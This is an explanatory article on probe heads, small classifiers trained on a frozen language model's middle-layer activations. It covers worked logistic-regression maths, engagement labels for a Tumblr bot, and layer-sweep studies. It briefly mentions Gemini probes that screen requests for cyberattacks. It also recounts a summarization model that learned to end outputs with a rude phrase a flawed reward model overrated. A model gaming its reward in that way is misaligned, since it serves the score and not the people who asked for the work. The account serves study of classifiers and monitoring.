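# Small classifier heads on the middle layers of transformers, and why those layers carry abstract features

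## What a probe head is

A probe head is a small classifier whose input is a list of numbers that a large language model computes while processing a text. Its output is the probability that the text has some property, such as being a favourable product review or a request for help with a cyberattack. The head is trained on texts with known labels, while the weights of the large model, called the *base model*, stay fixed. The simplest head is a single weighted sum, a statistical method much older than language models. Even this can classify well, because the base model has already done most of the interpretation. If the base model was going to process the text anyway, the head adds almost no computation.

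Researchers mostly say "probe" or "probing classifier". Engineers call a small output module on a larger network a "head". The same models also contain attention heads and a language-modelling head. Below, "head" alone means the probe head.

### One sentence through a transformer

The base models are decoder-only transformers, the usual design for systems that write text. They work from left to right and predict what comes next at each point. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the design with a sentence that is also useful here: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired."

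A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here it might produce eleven, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. At this stage, "it" gets the same vector in every sentence, apart from some marking of position, so the vector contains nothing about chickens or roads.

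The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually between 12 and 96, sometimes more. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, which can serve as the running example.

Each layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a feedforward network, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. In a simplified version of attention, the model computes the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) of the vector for a token such as "it" with the vector of every token up to that point. It turns these scores into weights that sum to one, then adds up the vectors using those weights. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "chicken" and "road" get most of the weight, since "it" could refer to either. Real models multiply the vectors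 by learned matrices first, and they run several of these computations in parallel, each called an attention head.

Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so every token has a running total that grows from layer to layer. This total is the *residual stream*, and Jurafsky and Martin credit the picture to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes it as a sum, which in words comes to

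h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added,

where h(0) is the starting vector and h(ℓ) the vector after layer ℓ. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. The eleven-token sentence gives 11 × 32 = 352 activations in the running example, or about 1.4 million numbers, and a head could take any of them as its input.

The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "it" cannot depend on "tired", which comes later. If the sentence ended in "wide" instead, so that "it" meant the road, every layer's activations at "it" would be unchanged. Only the final token's activations can depend on the whole text, so a head that judges a whole text has to use the final token or combine many tokens into one score, which is called *pooling*.

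The language-modelling head multiplies the last layer's output vector by one more matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After "because it was too", a decent model will give "tired" a fairly high probability. The language-modelling head is therefore a linear classifier on the last layer, with the vocabulary as its set of classes. A probe head is the same kind of classifier, but it predicts different classes and can use a different layer.

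Models differ in how many layers they have, so it helps to give a layer's position as its *relative depth*, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 48 of 96 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### The linear probe

The simplest head is the linear probe, which statisticians know as logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. If activations have 4,096 entries, the head has 4,097 parameters.

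For example, suppose x has three entries, with x = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the head's output is a 73% probability that the text has the property.

Training needs a measure of how wrong that is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not. If the text in the example has it, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If it does not, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The penalty climbs steeply for confident mistakes: a prediction of 0.99 for a text without the property costs 4.6.

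Gradient descent then adjusts w and b in the direction that lowers the loss. For this loss, that means subtracting a small multiple of (p − y)x from w and the same multiple of (p − y) from b. If y = 1 and the multiple is 0.5, the weights move to about (1.07, 0.34, 1.07) and b to −0.37, and the same text now gets a probability of 0.87 and a loss of 0.14. Real training repeats this step many times, using thousands of texts at once. One reason people like linear probes is that their loss has no local minima worse than the global minimum where training could get stuck. Training changes only w and b, not the base model.

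Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use this loss for the heads they built at Google DeepMind. Their linear version computes w·x for every token and averages the results over the text. (For a linear probe this is the same as averaging the vectors first and scoring the average.)

A weighted sum cannot recover every property that a vector's entries determine. For example, suppose a property holds exactly when one of two entries is positive and the other is negative. No choice of w and b will pick out those cases. Information that a weighted sum can recover is called *linearly accessible*. More complex heads can recover some of the other information, but they need more computation and usually more labelled data.

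### Probes as instruments

Researchers first built probes to find out what was going on inside networks. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The name, and the practice of putting a linear classifier on every layer of a deep network, come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). That paper compares probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a machine without affecting it.

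Their networks classified images, and the probes chose among the same classes as the networks. When there are many classes, a probe computes softmax(W·h + b), the formula above with one row of weights per class. On ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the test pictures. The error fell almost continuously with depth, to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

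Alain and Bengio discuss why that result seems puzzling. Each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output, so it can't hold information about the picture that the previous layer lacked. The raw pixels hold the most information, yet probes do worst on them. Probes do better on deeper layers because the information there is in a form they can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by printing the bytes of a photograph of a lion next to the photograph. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion far more easily from the photograph. In a transformer, the same argument applies to all of a layer's activations taken together. It does not apply to a single token's activation, because attention can add information from earlier tokens that the activation lacked in the previous layer.

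In one experiment, passing images of digits through the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. So a good score alone does not show that the network has learned anything about the property being probed.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov counts this among the main limits of the method, because the probe and the base model learn in separate steps, and a correlation between activations and a property leaves open whether the property plays any part in the model's own predictions. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) contrasts ordinary classifiers, which people build to perform well on real data, with probes, which measure how easy a property is to decode. A weak head is better for this purpose because a large probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its score no longer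 measures the base model.

### Probes as products

For someone who wants a working classifier, the score matters much more than where the skill comes from. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) is an early example from OpenAI. The team trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), with no labels for which reviews were favourable. A recurrent network is an older design that updates one state vector as it moves through a text, and this one had a single layer of 4,096 units. The team then used labelled examples to fit a logistic regression to the network's final state after each text.

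On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, this linear classifier reached 91.8% accuracy, against 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post that announced the work, it needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier network that had used 6,920, and 232 to match the ensemble.

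Most of the sentiment signal was in one unit. On a set of longer film reviews, a simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The team also answered Belinkov's question about use by fixing the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, which mostly came out favourable or unfavourable to match. The unit's value depended on more than the number of cheerful words. In "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral by itself. Sentiment is often an *abstract property*, which here means a property of a text's meaning or effect that no single word or short phrase determines.

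The same work showed the limits of a frozen model. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times as many raised it by little more than one percentage point. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only counts of short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suspected that the network represented hospitality and atmosphere poorly because it was trained on product reviews. They also expected models with every layer trained for the task to outperform a linear head once labels were plentiful.

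*Fine-tuning* starts from the same base model but uses the labelled examples to change the model's own weights, so every layer can adapt to the task. With enough labels, it is a stronger method than training a probe head. But it produces a different model. If the original still has to answer users, the operator must run both, whereas any number of probe heads can share one frozen model.

A third option is to *prompt* a language model with the text and a written question, and take its answer as the classification. This needs no training, and changing the definition only requires rewording the question. But it takes a full run of a second model for every text. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking all of a system's traffic with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. A linear head in the running example needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, on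 activations the base model has already computed.

That arithmetic is why heads have moved into products. The heads Kramár and colleagues describe screen requests to Gemini for signs of cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has deployed such heads in public versions of Gemini. If a head's score passes a threshold, the system can step in before it writes more. Unlike a mistaken reading in a research paper, a mistake here can lead the system to turn away an honest programmer or help an attacker.

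The 2017 network had only one layer, but a transformer has dozens, so we have to choose which one the head reads. In Alain and Bengio's curve, the last layer does best, but their network learned from the same labels their probes predicted, and its last layer fed a linear classifier for those labels. A language model's last layer feeds a linear classifier for the next token, so it may not be the best layer for predicting sentiment, malice, or whether a post will draw replies. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model, where many others have found that heads do well.

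## Defining what to predict, with engagement as the example

How well a layer predicts depends on what it is predicting, so building a head starts with the *label*, the right answer for each training text. For many properties, someone has to write a definition and pay people to apply it to thousands of texts. For engagement, which is roughly how much people react to a post, the platform already counts the likes. But raw counts make a bad label, and fixing them takes several decisions that affect what the head learns.

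### A bot that published one candidate in ten

A good example is nostalgebraist-autoresponder, a Tumblr bot that users called Frank. Its creator, nostalgebraist, explains in a 2025 comment that the bot began as an imitation of nostalgebraist's own blog. It first ran on the second-largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, then on the largest. These early versions picked up names and surface style but were very incoherent. As the bot became popular, nostalgebraist's aim shifted from amusing friends to entertaining Tumblr users in general, and the fine-tuning data grew from one blog to a huge collection of Tumblr posts.

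The bot's base model changed too. *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-2_7b* (2021), a set of model files from May of that year, contains a version built on GPT-Neo, and *nostalgebraist-autoresponder-6_1b* contains a larger one. By the end, the bot ran on Llama 1 13B. Each upgrade required retraining the heads, because the entries of an activation mean something different in each model and the vectors may differ in length. The labels could be reused, since they depend only on the posts and their readers.

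For each post, the base model generated about ten candidates, and several classifiers scored them to decide which one to publish. The most important classifier predicted engagement. The comment doesn't give the rule for combining the scores. The simplest rule would be to publish the candidate with the highest engagement score.

### Turning counts into labels

The engagement classifier predicted whether a post would get a lot of likes and reblogs *relative to a rolling mean of posts from around the same time*. (A reblog republishes the post on another user's blog, where that user's followers can see it.) A rolling mean is an average over a window of time that moves along with the date. If post i gets n(i) likes and reblogs, and the mean for posts around that date is m(i), the label is

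y(i) = 1 if n(i) / m(i) > c, and 0 otherwise,

where c is a cut-off. The comment gives neither the cut-off nor the length of the window.

To see why the division matters, suppose all the training posts come from one blog, whose average post gets 10 reactions in January and 200 in December. Here are four invented posts, each labeled by two rules. The first rule is whether the post got more than 50 reactions, and the second is whether its count was above the rolling mean.

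| Post | Reactions | Rolling mean | Ratio | Over 50? | Over the mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, good joke | 30 | 10 | 3.0 | no | yes |
| January, dull reply | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | no | no |
| December, good joke | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | yes | yes |
| December, dull reply | 120 | 200 | 0.6 | yes | no |

Under the raw-count rule, the dull December reply counts as a success and the good January joke as a failure. Nearly every December post passes and nearly every January post fails, so a head can do very well in training by learning what December posts look like. Those posts might look different because the bot had a better base model by then, or because Tumblr users were discussing a different television show.

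That knowledge doesn't help the head choose among ten candidates, since they all belong to the same day. It can even make the choice worse, because the head will score a candidate higher just for mentioning the December show. Dividing by the rolling mean removes most of the difference between months, so the head has to learn from differences between posts published at about the same time.

A few posts get enormous counts, which can pull the mean far above the count for a typical post. Suppose that in a window of 20 posts, 18 get 100 reactions, one gets 250 and one gets 4,000. The mean is about 300, so the post with 250 reactions counts as a failure even though it was the second best. The median is 100, so the same post got 2.5 times the median. Averaging the logarithms of the counts also helps, because the step from 100 to 200 is then as large as the step from 2,000 to 4,000.

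Posts also need equal time to collect reactions, or yesterday's posts will look worse than last month's. *The Single-File Test* (2026), an evaluation of web pages written by language models, counted each X post's impressions, the number of times X showed it to someone, over a fixed 24-hour window. The choice of what to count also matters, because impressions depend heavily on the platform's ranking system, while a like or a reblog requires a reader to do something.

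The label also doesn't reflect why people reacted. nostalgebraist notes that the classifier predicted engagement of any kind, positive or negative. A post gets the same label whether a hundred people reblog it to mock it or because they love it. Predicting only positive engagement would require separating the two, for example by reading the comments people add when they reblog.

A yes-or-no label also discards the difference between posts at 1.1 and 20 times the mean. Predicting the logarithm of the ratio instead keeps that information, but it also trains the head to fit differences that are mostly luck, such as whether a post got 90 reactions or 110.

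Labels can apply to whole texts or to parts of them. In OpenAI's work on training models with human preferences, people judged whole summaries. In *on learning to summarize*, a September 2020 post responding to that work, nostalgebraist asks why people couldn't simply mark the words that are wrong. In "Paris, the capital of Canada", the problem is "Canada", but a model given only a judgement on the whole text has to work that out from many examples. Marking words seems a good idea for factual errors, but it isn't possible for engagement, because readers like or reblog a post as a whole and nobody records which word led to the like. An engagement head therefore has to learn from one label per post, even though the base model computes activations for every token.

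### How much the text decides

Even a carefully defined engagement label is noisy. If the bot published the same joke on two evenings, one copy might reach a user with 50,000 followers and the other might not. Each reblog shows the post to more people, who can reblog it again, so small early differences can grow into large ones.

*The Single-File Test* found that exposure was highly concentrated and depended on the platform. It used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the logarithm of each post's reach from information available before the 24 hours began. The predictions were weak on posts outside the training data. A separate task was to predict how many lines of HTML a language model would write for a web page. Knowing only the model's family gave an R² of 0.58, meaning that it accounted for 58% of the variation. Reach is evidently harder to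 predict, at least with such a small regression model. The regression didn't use a language model's activations, so its weak predictions don't limit how well a head could do.

But there is a limit, and it depends on the label. Suppose we write the logarithm of a post's engagement, after correcting for the rolling mean, as

log engagement = effect of the text + everything else,

where the two parts are independent. Let q be the share of the total variance that comes from the text. A head that knew the effect of the text exactly would still have a correlation of only √q with the observed counts. If q is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71. If q is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.32, and a head with a correlation of 0.3 is nearly perfect.

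So a low correlation can mean a bad head or a noisy label. In principle, one can tell these apart by publishing the same texts twice to similar audiences, because the correlation between the two sets of counts is an estimate of q. This is hard in practice, since a bot's regular readers would probably notice the repeats and a joke is usually less funny the second time.

Much of the research on engagement models how posts spread, including most of the earlier systems surveyed in *Before It's Too Late* (2025), a paper on predicting engagement with misinformation and disinformation. DeepCas follows random paths through the network of users to predict how large a chain of reposts on X will become. DeepInf uses data on users within two steps of a given user to predict whether that user will repost, like or follow. SNPP treats reposts as events in time and predicts how many there will be.

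These methods can help a platform predict which existing post is about to spread widely. They don't help much with choosing among ten drafts, which have no reposts yet and would all come from the same account with the same followers, so they differ only in their text.

### What choosing among ten candidates gains

A weak predictor of engagement can still be useful if the bot can choose among several candidates. Let s be the head's score and y the engagement a candidate would get, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

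y = r·s + √(1 − r²)·e,

where e is random noise, independent of s, that also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The bot publishes the candidate with the highest s. The noise e still averages zero for that candidate, so the expected engagement is r times the expected highest score. For ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected highest value is about 1.54. If r is 0.3, the gain is 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations. Here are the gains for other numbers of candidates and for a better head.

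| Candidates | Expected highest score | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The second candidate adds more to the gain than any later one. Going from 10 candidates to 100 requires ten times as much text generation and raises the gain from 0.46 to 0.75. Keeping 10 candidates and doubling the correlation raises it to 0.92, which would take more than 500 candidates at the original correlation. Once a bot writes ten drafts per post, improving the head is probably a better use of effort than writing more drafts.

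To convert this gain into reactions, suppose that one standard deviation of engagement among the candidates is 1.5 doublings, a factor of about 2.8. A gain of 0.46 standard deviations is then 0.69 doublings, so a typical post would get about 1.6 times as many reactions. That would be a large improvement for a blog. But the head accounts for only 9% of the variance (0.3 squared), so the result of any single choice is still mostly luck. The published candidate would do better than the median candidate only about two times in three.

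In this calculation, r has to be the correlation among candidates *for the same post*. Tumblr users sent the bot questions, and some questions surely produced more popular answers than others, whatever the bot wrote. A head could predict engagement quite well across a year of posts by recognizing the popular topics. But that doesn't help the bot choose among ten answers to one question, because all ten share the same topic.

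The correlation among candidates is hard to measure, because only one of the ten gets published and the other nine never receive a count. The published ones are also the ones the previous head scored highly. If a certain kind of joke never scores high enough to be published, the next head has no examples from which to learn that people enjoy it. Publishing a random candidate now and then would help, though some posts would be worse.

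### What selection did to the bot

According to nostalgebraist, selection made the bot "(often if not always) very funny". It did not make the bot sycophantic (inclined to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear) and, if anything, did the opposite.

The second result may seem surprising, since the selector was trained on a form of human approval. One possible explanation is that the approval came from the audience. When a bot answers a question in public, the person who asked is one reader among hundreds, and an answer that teases the asker may entertain the others more than a compliment would. Training on the asker's own ratings would create a different incentive. nostalgebraist does not offer this explanation, and the comment includes no measurement of sycophancy that could test it.

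The evidence that selection made the bot funnier is also informal, consisting of the author's judgement and a collection of posts that the author calls cherry-picked. Over the same years, the base models got much better and the training data changed from one blog to a large part of Tumblr, and either change could have made the bot funnier without any selection. Publishing a randomly chosen candidate half the time and comparing engagement counts would show whether selection raised engagement. Testing whether the selected posts were funnier would require human raters who didn't know which posts the head had selected.

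Still, selection plausibly explains part of it. Jokes do well on Tumblr, and a base model that imitates Tumblr posts will sometimes write a good joke. Choosing the best of ten makes the good ones more common.

The head also can't learn what the label leaves out. The label scores each post separately, so it doesn't measure whether one post is consistent with another. nostalgebraist reports that the bot was "wildly inconsistent" about its own traits from one post to the next and had no stable character beyond being entertaining. Selection may not have caused this, but it would not have corrected it. The label doesn't measure truth either, so a false claim that gets many reblogs has the same label as a true one that gets as many. If outrage gets reblogs, the head will learn to prefer candidates that provoke it.

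In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist describes an extreme example of optimizing for a predicted score, from OpenAI's summarization work. OpenAI trained a *reward model* to predict which summaries people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries with high predicted scores. Normally a penalty kept the language model close to its original behaviour. When OpenAI left the penalty out, the summaries kept ending in the same rude phrase. The reward model matched human preferences well on ordinary summaries, but it mistakenly gave high scores to that phrase, so the language model learned to use it.

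Choosing among ten candidates applies much milder pressure than reinforcement learning does. If the base model writes a particular text with probability p, the chance that it appears among ten candidates is at most 10p, so selection can make the bot publish it at most ten times as often. An odd post that the base model writes once in 100,000 tries will appear at most once in 10,000 posts, however high its score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless someone adds one. The tenfold limit offers less protection when bad behaviour is already common. If one candidate in ten is needlessly cruel and cruelty gets reblogs, selection could make most of the published posts cruel.

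### Where the bot's heads read, and which layers worked

nostalgebraist put the classifiers inside the language model to save memory. A model has to sit in a graphics card's memory while it runs. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 1 13B takes up about 26 gigabytes, and a separate model of the same size to judge the candidates would take up another 26. The bot instead used small heads that took activations from inside the model already in memory. That model had also been through fine-tuning on Tumblr posts, which probably made its activations more useful for predicting what Tumblr users would like.

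The heads were more complex than a linear probe. The 2025 comment describes them, from memory, as a single transformer block followed by a linear classifier. In 2020, when the bot ran on GPT-2, the head that chose among candidates had two new transformer blocks, which read two different layers of the frozen base model.

In the 2025 comment, nostalgebraist recalls that layers "right in the middle" worked best "by far", especially for abstract things like predicting engagement. Nostalgebraist had already reported the finding in September 2020, so it doesn't rest only on a five-year-old memory that later research may have influenced. After many searches over possible settings, nostalgebraist had chosen layers 8 and 24, and found that heads reading layers near the middle were "dramatically superior" to heads that didn't. The later layers were surprisingly useless, which was one of the puzzles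 behind the logit lens, a method for examining a model's intermediate layers that nostalgebraist published at about the same time.

The exact depths of layers 8 and 24 are a little unclear because two posts imply different layer counts. The 2020 post lists 42 layers for the model, which would put the two layers at relative depths of 0.19 and 0.57. But *interpreting GPT*, which nostalgebraist posted twelve days earlier, numbers the layers of the largest GPT-2 from 0 to 47, which makes 48 layers and depths of about 0.17 and 0.50. Either way, one layer was near the middle and the other was in the first fifth of the model, so the head that won the search did not rely on the middle alone.

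Neither account gives any scores. "Dramatically superior" suggests a gap too large to be luck, but a search over many settings can make the best one look better than it is, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. The heads also had transformer blocks of their own, which could process the activations further, so a linear probe might do best on a different layer. The evidence from the bot is one experienced builder's report, made at the time and repeated later, that the middle layers beat the last ones for predicting engagement.

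A brief search found no study that predicts engagement from a language model's activations, and no layer-by-layer scores for nostalgebraist's bot. Published studies do compare all the layers of a model on how well they predict other properties.

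## Choosing the layer

The safest way to choose a layer is to train the same kind of head on every layer and compare the scores, which is called a *layer sweep*. This takes little compute because the base model has to process each text only once, no matter how many heads one trains on its activations.

### Running a layer sweep

Choosing a layer starts with dividing the labelled texts into training, validation and test sets, running the base model on every text, and storing the activations from all the layers. Storage can be a problem. In the running example of 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, the activations for one token take up about 262 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so a post of 500 tokens takes up 131 megabytes and 10,000 such posts take up 1.3 terabytes. Storing only the average of each post's token vectors at each layer cuts this to 2.6 gigabytes. This loses nothing for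 a linear probe whose token scores would be averaged anyway, but a head that treats tokens unequally requires every token's vectors.

The next step is to train a head of the same design on each layer. Activations can be much larger in some layers than in others, and training usually includes a penalty on large weights. The penalty restricts a head more when its inputs are small, because small inputs need large weights. Rescaling each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training texts removes most of this difference. Tuning the penalty's strength separately for each layer also helps, because a single strength may suit some layers better than others and skew the comparison.

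The heads in the sweep should pool tokens the same way as the finished classifier, because the best layer for the final token can differ from the best layer for the relevant word.

The final step is to pick a layer using the validation scores, measure only that layer's head on the test set, and report that test score. Scoring all 32 heads on the test set and reporting the highest makes the test set a second validation set and leaves no untouched data.

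### How far ahead luck can put a layer

Even with a separate test set, it's easy to read too much into a sweep. For a head with a true accuracy of 80%, measured on 400 validation texts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. If all 32 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would on average be 2.07 standard errors too high. The top-scoring layer would seem to be about 84% accurate, 4 points better than the typical layer.

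In practice the errors are correlated, because every head faces the same texts and a mislabelled post counts against nearly all of them. Let ρ be the correlation between any two layers' errors. The part of the error that all the layers share moves every score up or down together, so it has no effect on which layer wins. Only the rest matters, and the expected inflation becomes

2.07 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error.

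If ρ is 0.75, that is about 2 points instead of 4.

If the layers are equally good, choosing the luckiest one doesn't make the classifier worse. It does inflate the measured accuracy, but measuring again on the test set corrects that. Luck is a bigger problem for conclusions about where in the model a property is easiest to read. Testing only the chosen layer doesn't help with that, because there is nothing to compare it with.

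A better way to compare two layers is to choose them in advance, run both heads on the same texts, and count only the texts where one head is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the head on layer 16 is right and the head on the last layer is wrong on 30 texts out of 400, and the reverse happens on 18. Layer 16 leads by 12 texts, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is roughly √(30 + 18) / 400, or 1.7 points, so the lead could easily be luck. With 4,000 texts and the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.55 points and the lead would be convincing.

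A real peak in the curve should be several layers wide, because each layer only adds to the running total and neighbouring layers usually have similar activations. If a single layer stands out from both its neighbours, it probably does so by chance. Correlated errors can also produce a small rise across several layers, so it's worth repeating the sweep with a different split of the texts.

### BERT, Image GPT and 32 tasks

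In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed BERT, a Google transformer that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. They found that the best layer depended on the property. Information about a sentence emerged across the layers in roughly the order in which older language software computed it. Parts of speech came first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing.

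Image GPT (Chen and colleagues, 2020) is more similar to the models in this reference. It is a GPT-2-style transformer that OpenAI trained to predict images one pixel at a time. Its middle layers worked best for classifying images, and later in 2020 nostalgebraist reported that GPT-2's middle layers also worked best for predicting Tumblr engagement. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) lists Image GPT among several models with this pattern.

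In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, testing every layer of models from five families on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection for judging how well vectors represent texts. Pythia and Llama 3 are decoder-only transformers. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The other two families were BERT and LLM2Vec, a set of language models that other researchers had converted to read in both directions.

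On average, the best layer beat the last by 2 to 16 percentage points, and it was often near the middle. This held for all the architectures. These average gains are better evidence than another result Skean and colleagues report, that some intermediate layer beat the last in nearly every task. If a model had 24 equally good layers, at least one of the other 23 would beat the last by chance 23 times out of 24. Averaging over 32 tasks cancels out most of that luck.

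But most of these tasks don't involve a trained head. They divide into the following kinds, listed with the benchmark's usual way of scoring each.

| Kind of task | Number | Example | How the vectors are used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | Emotion in a tweet | Train a logistic regression |
| Sentence similarity | 9 | Do two sentences mean the same? | Compare similarity with human ratings |
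| Clustering | 6 | Group papers by subject | Group nearby vectors |
| Reranking | 4 | Find duplicate questions | Sort by similarity |
| Pair classification | 3 | Do two tweets paraphrase each other? | Apply a threshold to similarity |

In 22 of the 32 tasks, the score depends directly on which vectors are close together, so every direction in the vector affects the score, including directions irrelevant to the task. A trained head can give those directions small weights, so the last layer's vectors could do badly on similarity and still work well with a head. The 2% to 16% range therefore probably overstates how much a probe head gains from using a middle layer.

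Only some of the tasks test abstract properties. Four of the ten classification tasks come fairly close: predicting the star rating of an Amazon review, the emotion in a tweet, the sentiment of a tweet, and whether a comment is toxic. In five others, the classifier identifies what someone is asking a bank or a voice assistant to do, or the general topic of the request, and a word like "card" or "alarm" often reveals the answer. The last is detecting counterfactual statements in reviews, where phrases such as "I wish it had" are strong clues. Most of the clustering tasks group scientific papers or forum posts by subject, which also depends largely on vocabulary. None of the 32 tasks involves predicting how readers will react to a text.

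Skean and colleagues also found a way to choose a layer without labels. They made two damaged copies of each text, by splitting words and changing characters, and ran both through the model. A metric called DiME measures how much better the two copies of one text match than randomly paired copies do. Choosing Pythia-410M's layer by this metric raised its average score on the benchmark by 3% over the last layer. The method could be useful when there are too few labels for a sweep. But the 3% comes from one small model, and because the method doesn't use labels, it picks the same layer for detecting sarcasm as for detecting spam.

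### Smaller gains with trained heads

A newer study by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, is closer to how people use probe heads because it used only classification tasks and logistic regression probes. The researchers tested nine language models on 24 tasks in 31 languages, including Kurdish sentiment and Swahili news topics. For each text, they averaged the vectors of all tokens except special ones, such as the marker for the start of the text.

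They also looked inside each layer, where the feedforward network takes as input a normalized copy of the residual stream, in which each token's vector has a standard size. A head can read this copy instead of the residual stream. The table gives the average accuracy on the last layer's residual stream, followed by the change in percentage points from reading at 60% depth instead.

| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% | Normalized copy at 60% |
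|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 |

Moving from the last layer to 60% depth in the residual stream raised accuracy by only about half a point on average, and lowered it in one model. Picking the best layer for each model after seeing the test scores would have gained roughly one point. A layer sweep on 400 validation texts could not detect a half-point difference.

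These gains are much smaller than the ones in *Layer by Layer*. One likely reason is that the newer study used only trained heads. But it also used newer models and many more languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. An average over 24 tasks can also hide a large effect on one of them. A head that predicts engagement might gain far more than half a point from a middle layer, as nostalgebraist's did, or might gain nothing.

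Reading the normalized copy made a bigger difference than changing the layer. Odonnat and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that a few tokens have very large vectors in the residual stream that dominate the average, and normalization makes the tokens' contributions more equal. If so, an easy change to try is scaling each token's vector to the same length before averaging, which would capture part of the gain.

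The gains in the last column are probably a little too high, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the normalized copy at 60% depth after seeing how every option scored on the same models and tasks. The best layer for the normalized copy was between 50% and 70% depth in all nine models, so the choice of depth does not rest on one model. Still, the rule did not improve accuracy in about 22% of the 216 combinations of model and task.

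### Properties that peak earlier or later

Averages over many tasks also hide differences between properties. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) used very short texts to separate simple meanings from more complicated ones. The main model was the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3b.

Bogdan trained classifiers to predict features that people had listed for 300 objects, such as whether they are edible. In the simplest texts, which named one object (e.g. "An apple"), these features were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, at relative depths of 0.07 to 0.25. So if a head reads a single word to predict a property of that word, a layer before the middle should work better.

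Performance on relations between two things peaked in layers 8 to 12. One task was to predict how likely people thought it was to find an object in a given place, such as a tractor on a farm. Another was to predict whether an animal would eat a given food. Performance on analogies with four objects peaked in layers 10 to 15, or relative depths of 0.36 to 0.54. The classifier had to distinguish "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from a version with the last two objects swapped. Both versions contain the same words and the same related pairs, so recognizing the objects isn't enough.

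One would expect this order if more abstract properties take more layers to compute. But the gap between relations and analogies is small, and some of the experiments had little data. The experiment on whether two words are related used only sixty pairs, each in both orders, so its peak could easily be a layer or two off.

Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler after each short text and read the activations of the last word. The classifiers still did better than chance, but they now did best at deeper layers. Many heads read only the final token, so the best layer for the same property can change depending on how far back in the text the evidence is.

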